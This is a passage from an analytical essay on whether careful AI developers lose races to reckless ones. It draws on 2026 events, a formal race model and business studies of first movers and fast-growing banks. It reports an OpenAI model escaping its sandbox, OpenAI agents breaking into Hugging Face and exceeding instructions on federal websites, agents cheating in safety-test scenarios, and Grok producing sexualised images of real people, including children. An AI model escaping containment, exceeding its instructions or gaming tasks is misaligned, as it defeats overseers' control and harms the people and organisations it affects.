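*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, explains the apparent contradiction. The institute had first tested an early version from inside Anthropic, while the partners received the stronger one in April. Several of the benchmarks used for the comparison were also too easy to show a difference between the two companies' models. Epoch combined about fifteen tests and found that the partners' version was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead,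 with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Anthropic's real lead over OpenAI was therefore probably about four months, though the intervals overlap and the lead could have been much shorter. AISI had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months ahead can complete tasks 2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8 times as long.

Chinese developers weren't far behind either. On 30 June, 12 weeks after Mythos's restricted release, *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (Mallett, 2026) described a new Chinese model as a rival to Mythos in spotting flaws. But Epoch found that older models were already good at spotting flaws, and that Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in exploiting them.

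By then Anthropic had ended most of the restriction. On 9 June it launched Mythos 5 together with Claude Fable 5, a version for general use that limits what users can do, as *Behold Mythos!* describes. Anthropic must have lost some sales during the nine weeks the public waited, but it also got a lot of publicity, and some sceptics thought it had exaggerated the danger to get it.

The wait gave defenders some time. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. Epoch cautions that the increase may reflect funding as much as the model, because Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free use. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

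### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI, which had gained most from an early release in 2022, stopped some of its work twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused training of its most advanced models after one escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment where OpenAI tests it. AI agents from OpenAI had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) places these events in August, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) puts the first pause in July.

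The second pause came on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. In one case, they found publicly available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had added safeguards.

Altman had been discussing a voluntary pause with rivals earlier that month. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, points out that OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A pause in training can free computing power for customers, so safety may not have been the only motive.

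OpenAI later said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The effect is hard to see from outside. By 18 November a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was second in Artificial Analysis's index. But stopping a training run in September may delay a model due the following spring, so OpenAI's ranking could still fall.

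### Are the careful developers behind?

At the end of 2026, the most careful AI companies had stronger models than their less careful competitors. One would expect the opposite if caution made developers fall behind.

| Model | Capability rank, November 2026 | Runs with cheating, December 2026 | Developer's safety grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | First | 4.1% | C+ |
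| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Second | 0.8% | C+ |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | Third | 8.0% | C |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | Below the top three | 50.9% | D |

The cheating rates come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), for which Gray Swan, a security start-up, gave AI agents tasks in 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated. The grades come from the *AI Safety Index* of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Its expert panel graded eight developers on areas including risk assessment, published policies and plans for controlling more powerful systems. No developer did well, and none got more than a D for its plans to prevent a loss of control over AI.

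The cheating rate measures a model's behavior, which is only loosely related to how careful its developer is. Google made both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the worst rate Gray Swan reported, at 62.8%. A shared company policy evidently doesn't make every model behave the same way. A stronger model may also cheat less because it can do the task honestly, in which case its good safety score would come from capability.

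### What the Grok images cost xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had the worst grade of the four, and in early 2026 it had the worst scandal. In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real women to show them in underwear or transparent clothing, and would post the result publicly. Some of the pictures were of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, roughly 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

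xAI was reckless by the standards of the time. Its large competitors' image tools normally refused such requests, while xAI had introduced a "spicy" mode for sexual content the previous summer. It limited image generation on X to paying users on 9 January 2026 and blocked the undressing of real people some days later. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation. The European Commission opened another that month.

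The immediate financial cost to xAI was small. On 6 January, in the middle of the scandal, it announced that it had raised $20 billion, at a reported valuation of about $230 billion. In February Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but xAI's customers had little reason to leave, because the harm fell first on the women in the pictures, most of whom weren't customers. Binance's customers also had little reason to leave when it broke money-laundering rules.

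xAI didn't gain the lead by being reckless, either. In November 2026 Musk said the forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as one of Anthropic's models, according to International Business Times UK. xAI started in 2023, later than its main rivals, so the scandal probably had little to do with the gap.

### What so few companies can prove

Of the eight developers in the *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the three highest grades, and they also had the three best models. This overlap is unlikely to be pure chance. If grades and model quality were unrelated, the chance of the same three companies leading both lists would be 1 in 56, because there are 56 ways to choose three companies from eight.

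However, this doesn't show that care produces good models. A rich company can pay for safety researchers as well as computers. A company that leads can take its time, as Waymo could. Researchers who care about safety may be unusually able and prefer to work for developers that share their concern. The graders could give credit only for what a company disclosed, and the leaders face the most pressure to disclose.

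Separating these explanations would require comparing many developers that have similar funding, staff and starting dates but differ in caution, and there are only about three developers at the top. It is also unknown what would have happened if Anthropic had released Claude in 2022. The company might have become as famous as OpenAI, or it might have spent its money on free users and failed.

### A model of the race

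Theory can at least show when the fear of losing would make developers careless. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). It works as follows:

1. There are n teams, each trying to build the first transformative AI. Chance gives each team a skill level c between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters a lot compared with corner-cutting.
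2. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety slows a team down.
3. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
4. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe success at 1 − e. The number e stands for enmity. When e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

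Suppose all the teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team will overtake unless s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if that is lower.

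With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. At the same level of enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.5 or more can be completely safe. Closer races are therefore more dangerous, even if every team would much prefer a safe outcome.

The average risk depends on the number of teams and the importance of skill. For e = 1 and μ of at least 1, it works out as

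risk = 1 − (μ ÷ (n + 1)) × [1 − (1 − 1/μ)^(n + 1)].

| Importance of skill (μ) | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 2 | 42% | 67% |
| 4 | 23% | 45% |

The race is riskier with more teams because the top two are then likely to be closer together. It is safer when skill matters more, because the leader's advantage then tends to be too large for a rival to overcome by cutting corners.

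The most surprising result is that knowing more about the teams' skill can increase the risk. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, both choose full safety and the risk is zero if neither knows anyone's skill, including its own. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own skill, and 42% if both know everything. A team that knows nothing may already be well ahead or too far behind to catch up, so reducing safety would often make no difference. But a leader that knows it is barely ahead must give up nearly all of its safety to stay there.

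These percentages aren't forecasts. The model has one finish line and one winner, whereas the lead in AI has changed hands repeatedly without ending the competition. The model also leaves out regulators, customers who avoid unreliable products, and safety research that makes AI systems more useful, all of which would make carelessness less attractive. It is most relevant if developers believe that one of them will soon gain a permanent advantage, for instance by having AI build better AI.

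Some people at AI companies seem to believe that holding back would lose their company the lead. Curi and colleagues report that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with much of Coxon's criticism but believed the company was trying its best.

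### Promises that depend on rivals

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. These frameworks reflect the same fear of rivals.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that real-world risks have changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, check that it doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

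Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar provision in a footnote from 2024. The provision allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. The company would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training a model if it couldn't guarantee adequate protection in advance. Time reported that, under the new version, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A critic in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety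 Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* said that all AI companies give in to their incentives, and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked most about safety.

There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If one developer stops and the others carry on, the dangerous system still gets built, and the people who worried about it have less influence over how it works. A promise too damaging for any developer to keep would also be worth little.

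Critics reply that the clauses help create the race that the companies fear. If every developer may loosen its safeguards after a rival does, one careless release can free them all from their promises. Each company also has reason to prepare to use its own clause in case another company does. The psychologist Gary Marcus, commenting on OpenAI's clause in 2025, argued that the company was basing its decisions on competition rather than safety.

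The objection is stronger against Anthropic's condition, which depends on who is leading, than against OpenAI's, which requires a rival to have released something dangerous. If every company adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one would have to slow down at a time, and it could speed up again as soon as another overtook it. With the top rank changing within a month, each of the three leading developers could often say sincerely that it was behind.

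Anthropic did keep some limits that cost it business. In the same month as the policy change, it refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. According to Atlas Daily, the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Anthropic quickly lost business to a rival, but its contract had been worth up to $200 million, a small amount for a company that investors valued at $1.75 trillion nine months later.

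### Proposals for joint limits

If no developer dares to slow down alone, they could agree to do so together. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed "for much longer". In November he proposed industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

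Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, with the first limit depending on whether people can still monitor what the models do. A developer that reached a limit would have to show adequate safeguards before going further, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin reports that OpenAI argued for shared rules so that cautious companies wouldn't fall behind.

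The race model shows why such an agreement is attractive and why it is fragile. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the outcome without an agreement is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the second team. If both accept full safety, the leader still wins, and the value rises to 1 for the leader and 0.5 for the second team. But the second team could then secretly cut its safety to just under 0.8 and win, which would be worth nearly 0.8 to it. So the agreement needs inspection, but OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It also doesn't give a figure for the first limit.

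*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would verify its safety practices and report incidents. The plan is part of an answer, and it would be more convincing if every leading developer did the same.

Governments might not help developers pause. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Curi and colleagues. The risk of losing the lead to China depends on how long a pause would last. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, 93 days behind the leading proprietary models on 3 December. With that lead, American developers could probably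 stop for a few weeks and stay ahead, but not for a year. This assumes that Chinese developers would progress as fast without new American models to learn from, which is doubtful.

Pachocki suggests perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text. As the model reads a passage, it gives a probability to each possible next word (more exactly, each piece of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next, and perplexity is e^loss. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and raising that probability to 1/6 lowers the perplexity to 6. The companies could agree, for example, not to go below 6 until they had shown that they could monitor such a model.

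Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures and admitted that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. In the race model, knowing where rivals stand is dangerous when the competitors are close. But competitors can't enforce a joint limit without that knowledge, so publication makes most sense if an agreement follows soon.

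Anthropic answered on 4 December with Kaplan's (2026) *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published the company's loss figures in return and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. Ten months after defending the end of Anthropic's unilateral promise, he proposed working with its main competitor on a joint promise. He thought it was most important to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight.

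Kaplan saw three problems with a limit based on loss. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the reinforcement learning that later teaches the model to write programs or solve scientific problems. It is also easy to game, because a developer could, for instance, train less on poetry and more on computer code, so that the average loss stayed above the limit while the model got better at programming. And it would push developers to shift effort to reinforcement learning.

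## Studies of many firms: how long early leads last

The AI industry has only three leading developers, too few to show how long an early lead usually lasts. Business researchers have studied this question for dozens of older products, and financial economists have followed hundreds of banks that grew at different speeds. Their samples include many forgotten failures. But none of these researchers classified firms as cautious or reckless, so their results bear only on whether being early or growing fast gives a firm a lasting advantage.

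### What became of the pioneers

Until about 1990, the evidence strongly favoured entering a market first. Much of it came from PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategy), a database in which companies described their own businesses. The pioneers in the database had an average market share of 29%, and almost half of them led their markets.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, saw three main problems with the PIMS data. PIMS left out firms that had failed, and it relied on the word of one person at each firm. It also counted a firm as a pioneer if the firm described itself as "one of the pioneers", even if it hadn't been first, and 52% of firms did so. A successful firm whose predecessors have vanished can easily come to believe it was first.

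Golder and Tellis instead drew on 450 articles and 125 books, preferring those published when each product was new. In the 1960s, for example, Financial World called Howard Johnson's a "pioneer in restaurant franchising", though a modern reader would guess that the phrase described McDonald's.

They defined a pioneer as the first firm to sell in a new product category, and counted it as a failure if it stopped selling there under its original brand. Of the 50 categories they studied, 14 were too old for them to identify the pioneer. In the other 36, the pioneer was often obscure. Chux sold disposable nappies 11 years before Pampers, and MITS sold personal computers six years before IBM.

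They also looked at "early leaders", the firms with the largest market share when sales of the product began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

Only four pioneers still led: Crisco in vegetable shortening, Coca-Cola in cola, Bell in telephones and RCA in colour television. On average, the early leaders had entered 13 years after the pioneers, or five years after in categories that began after the Second World War.

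Survivorship bias explains about half of the difference from the PIMS figure. The 19 pioneers that survived averaged a 19% share. Counting the 17 failures as zero brings the average for all 36 down to 10%. Golder and Tellis think most of the remaining gap arose because firms in the older data had wrongly called themselves pioneers.

Their choice of categories probably didn't cause the pioneers' poor results, since it should have made pioneers look better. They took 12 categories from a list of brands known for staying on top since 1923, and picked seven more because each had a famous pioneer.

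The comparison with early leaders is much less fair, because a firm counts as an early leader only if it has already beaten its rivals. The early-leader column therefore leaves out every late entrant that failed. When Xerox entered the copier market in 1959, about 30 companies were already making copying machines, and most of them appear in neither column. The table is good evidence that pioneers often lose, but it doesn't show that a firm would improve its chances by waiting. Most new entrants to any market eventually fail, so a 47% failure rate over several decades may not be unusually high.

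Researchers also disagree about whether Xerox was a pioneer. Golder and Tellis treat 3M as the copier pioneer and Xerox as a follower. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, object that Xerox pioneered plain-paper copiers, which they consider a separate market. Reclassifying Xerox would raise the share of pioneers still leading from 11% to 14%, so this case alone changes the result little. But if researchers define every market narrowly enough, they can classify any successful firm as a pioneer.

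### Why a lead lasts or fades

Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, two American business professors, did more than anyone to popularise the term "first-mover advantage", and have spent decades warning people not to take the advantage for granted. Lieberman and Montgomery argue that a lead lasts only if something specific protects it. They give four possibilities:

- **Technology that rivals can't copy**, because of a patent, secrecy or experience.
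- **Scarce resources** that the first firm takes, such as the best locations or a place in customers' memories.
- **Switching costs**, such as the time a customer's staff have spent learning the product.
- **Network effects**, such as those of PayPal and Binance.

Cruise had no comparable protection, since a passenger in San Francisco could simply book a Waymo.

In *First Movers Advantages* (1988), Lieberman and Montgomery had also listed what helps the firms that come later. Followers can copy the pioneer's work and learn from its mistakes. New technology may let them enter the market, and the pioneer may be too attached to its old product to respond. The paper cites a 1981 study in which imitators spent about 65% as much as the pioneer to duplicate patented inventions, and duplicated 60% of them within four years.

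Rivals also arrive sooner than they used to. The two professors cite a study of 46 major inventions in which competitors took an average of nearly 33 years to enter the market at the start of the twentieth century, but only 3.4 years for inventions from 1967 to 1986. After entering, though, a follower may need many more years to catch up with the leader.

How fast the market and its technology change also matters. Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla proposed a simple scheme in 2005, which Lieberman and Montgomery summarise:

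| | Technology changes slowly | Technology changes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Market changes slowly** | Scotch tape: a lead can last | Digital cameras: little advantage at any stage |
| **Market changes fast** | Sewing machines: a lead can last if the firm can serve the whole market | Personal computers: perhaps a quick profit, but rarely a lasting lead |

The scheme is plausible but imprecise, because Suarez and Lanzolla don't define "fast". Sewing machines are also an awkward example, since Golder and Tellis found that four firms were selling them two years before Singer, which later led the market. AI resembles the personal computer because its models and their uses both change within months. PayPal may have been closer to the sewing machine, because its market grew very quickly while its basic service, a card payment sent to an email address, changed little.

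Some later evidence supports the scheme. Europe's first mobile phone operators kept an advantage in market share and profit through the second generation of networks, then lost it when the third generation arrived, according to 2016 research described in UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, a 2002 study, also found that pioneers failed more often and had smaller market shares where later entrants could benefit from newer technology. It covers 36 product categories, the same number Golder and Tellis studied, so the samples may overlap.

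Network effects don't reliably protect pioneers. In a 2004 study of 45 products, cited by Lieberman and Montgomery, pioneers survived for a shorter time on average when network effects were strong. Large pioneers and those with radically new products did better. A likely reason for the shorter survival is that a network effect protects whichever firm becomes the standard, which needn't be the first. PayPal, which opened five months after eBay had bought Billpoint, is an example.

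### Does going first pay?

How long early leads appear to last depends heavily on what researchers measure. Pioneers tend to do well in market share. Even among American money market funds, which are easy to copy, Lieberman and Montgomery report an average share of 29.2% for the first fund of its kind, 19.2% for the second and 5.7% for the third. Results on survival range from a large disadvantage for pioneers to a moderate advantage.

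William Boulding and Markus Christen found in 2003 that pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable afterwards. They used the PIMS data, which leave out failed firms, so the early advantage may be smaller than they estimated. A founder who plans to sell the company after five years may still gain from being first, because the reversal comes much later.

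In a 1997 study described in UCLA Anderson Review, Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon examined how research methods affected findings about whether moving early gives firms an advantage. They found that researchers were far more likely to report an advantage if they measured market share. When they excluded those studies and a few with other questionable designs, they found no evidence of an advantage.

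An even harder problem is that pioneers may be unusually capable firms that would have succeeded whenever they entered. In 2023, Kubilay Cirik and Richard Makadok proposed comparing how a pioneer did with how the same firm would have done if it had waited. This is the right comparison, but nobody can directly observe the second outcome. Waymo's long lead, for example, may reflect its engineers as much as its early start.

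Lieberman now thinks that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", but that the outcome depends on the firm. A very large firm can usually wait for somebody else to create the market and then enter quickly. A small start-up has little choice but to go first, at least in some niche.

### Banks that grew fastest

Banking is a better test of fast growth because banks publish comparable accounts every year. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2018), in *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?*, followed listed American banks from the early 1970s to 2014. Each year they ranked the banks by loan growth over the previous three years, then compared how the stocks of the fastest-growing and slowest-growing quarters performed over the next three years.

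In a 2016 version of the study, which covers 664 banks, Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that the fast growers' shares returned 7.43 percentage points a year less than the slow growers'. If the slow growers returned 13% a year, about the median for all the banks, $100 invested in them would have grown to $144 after three years, while $100 in the fast growers would have grown to $118. The gap was still 5.4 points a year when the researchers compared each bank with companies of similar size, valuation and recent share performance.

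The fast growers' loans turned out worse. While they were growing, these banks earned more on their assets than the slow growers and set aside less money for bad loans, but both differences had reversed by the third year afterwards. Neither buying other banks nor growth in assets other than loans explained the result.

Low share returns mean that investors had paid too much for these banks' shares, not necessarily that the banks lost customers. A bank could disappoint its shareholders and still be much larger than before the boom, and anyone who sold at the top may have done very well.

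*Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) covers about 37,000 American banks between 1863 and 2024, of which more than 5,000 failed. According to the same researchers' summary, *Why Do Banks Fail?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), the assets of failing banks typically grew by over 30% after inflation between ten years and three years before they failed, then shrank. This growth was faster than at other banks and came mostly from property lending.

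This fits the study of share returns, and it shows that a bank heading for failure can look successful for most of a decade. But because it starts with banks that failed and works backward, it doesn't show what proportion of fast growers went on to fail.

### Early and fast are not the same as reckless

A pioneer can be very careful. Waymo started early on self-driving cars and is the industry's usual example of caution, while Uber started years later and was reckless. Crisco was also a pioneer, and nothing in the history of vegetable shortening suggests that it took risks its competitors refused.

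Fast-growing banks are closer to the reckless firms in the cases, but many of them apparently didn't know their loans were bad. Fahlenbrach and colleagues point out that a bank that understood the risk and accounted for it properly would have set aside more money for losses during the boom, not less. Stock analysts were also too optimistic about these banks. Fast growth was also seldom permanent. Of the 596 banks with enough data, 256 were in the fastest-growing quarter of banks at one time and the slowest-growing quarter at another.

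Managers may instead have known about the risk and hidden it to increase their pay, in which case they would also have set aside too little for losses. Fahlenbrach and colleagues consider this less likely, because auditors, investors and regulators would all have had to miss it for more than 40 years. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the incentive to hide losses remains even after people learn about it.

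Growth can also come from an advantage unrelated to bad loans. The mortgage lenders outside the banking system gained market share largely because the new rules didn't apply to them, and their borrowers defaulted only slightly more often.

### How long would a reckless lead last?

A simple calculation can combine the two main threats to a reckless leader. An accident, a prosecution or a run of withdrawals may ruin the firm, at a yearly rate h, or a careful rival may catch up, at a yearly rate e. If h is 0.15, the chance of ruin in any short period is 0.15 times the length of the period in years. Over a full year the chance is 13.9% rather than 15%, because a firm can only be ruined once.

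Assume that both rates stay constant, that they are independent of each other, and that ruin hits only the reckless firm. The chance that the lead still holds after t years is then exp(−(h + e) × t), where exp is the exponential function. Setting this to one half gives the median life of the lead:

median life = ln 2 ÷ (h + e), where ln 2 is about 0.693.

Some events could make a lead permanent before either threat arrives. Customers might all settle on one network, for example, or an AI developer might build a system that improves itself faster than any rival can follow. If such an event arrives at a yearly rate k, the chance that it comes while the lead still holds is

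k ÷ (k + h + e).

This is a race between three possible events, and each one's chance of coming first is its share of the total rate.

| | Fast-changing market | Slow-changing market |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of ruin (h) | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Rate of being caught (e) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Median life of the lead | 2.0 years | 9.9 years |
| Chance of a permanent lead if k = 0.30 | 46% | 81% |
| Chance of a permanent lead if k = 0.05 | 12.5% | 42% |

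The numbers are illustrations, not estimates. For scale, Correia and colleagues found that a bank in the worst 5% for both weak solvency and reliance on expensive funding had a more than 25% chance of failing within three years. That corresponds to a yearly failure rate of at least about 0.10 (−ln 0.75 ÷ 3), so 0.15 describes a very fragile firm.

If k is 0.30, a lead in a fast-changing market has nearly a 50% chance of becoming permanent, even when the median life of such leads is only two years. So the finding that most pioneers eventually lose their lead should reassure cautious institutions only where permanent leads are rare or slow to form.

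The formula also shows when recklessness might be worth the risk. Suppose a careful leader in the fast-changing market has a rate of ruin of 0.02 instead of 0.15. With k at 0.30, its chance of a permanent lead is 0.30 ÷ 0.52, or 58%, compared with 46% for the reckless leader. Recklessness is then worth the risk only if it makes a firm at least 1.25 times as likely to take the lead (0.65 ÷ 0.52). With k at 0.05, it would have to make the firm about 1.5 times as likely (0.40 ÷ 0.27). The sooner a lead can become permanent, the less recklessness has to raise a firm's chance of taking the lead to be worth the risk. This calculation counts only the first firm to lead and leaves out the value of regaining a lost lead.

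None of the three assumptions is quite right. If the rates were constant, the average lead would last 1.44 times as long as the median lead. Golder and Tellis found a median lead of five years for pioneers in 16 post-war categories, which would imply an average of about seven years, but the actual average was 12. A few leads lasted far longer than we would expect at a constant rate, presumably because something protected them.

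Ruin also tends to come late, which helps a reckless firm most when it can win a permanent lead early. The fast-growing banks looked healthier than their rivals at first, and Binance operated for more than six years before it pleaded guilty. If the reckless firm in the fast-changing market is safe from ruin for two years, and h is 0.15 after that, as before, the median life of its lead rises from 2.0 to 2.8 years. With k at 0.30, its chance of a permanent lead rises from 46% to 55%.

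The rates probably affect each other too. A leader that sees a rival approaching may cut its safety margin, as in the AI race model, so a higher e can raise h.

The assumption that ruin hits only the reckless firm matters most to its careful rival. It roughly held when California suspended Cruise's permits and let Waymo keep operating. It failed when FTX's collapse helped bring down Silvergate, though Silvergate was FTX's bank, not its competitor. In the fast-changing market, if no permanent lead forms, 43% of reckless leads end in ruin (0.15 ÷ 0.35). If half of those disasters also destroyed the careful firm, it would have about a 21% chance of being ruined by its rival's risk-taking.
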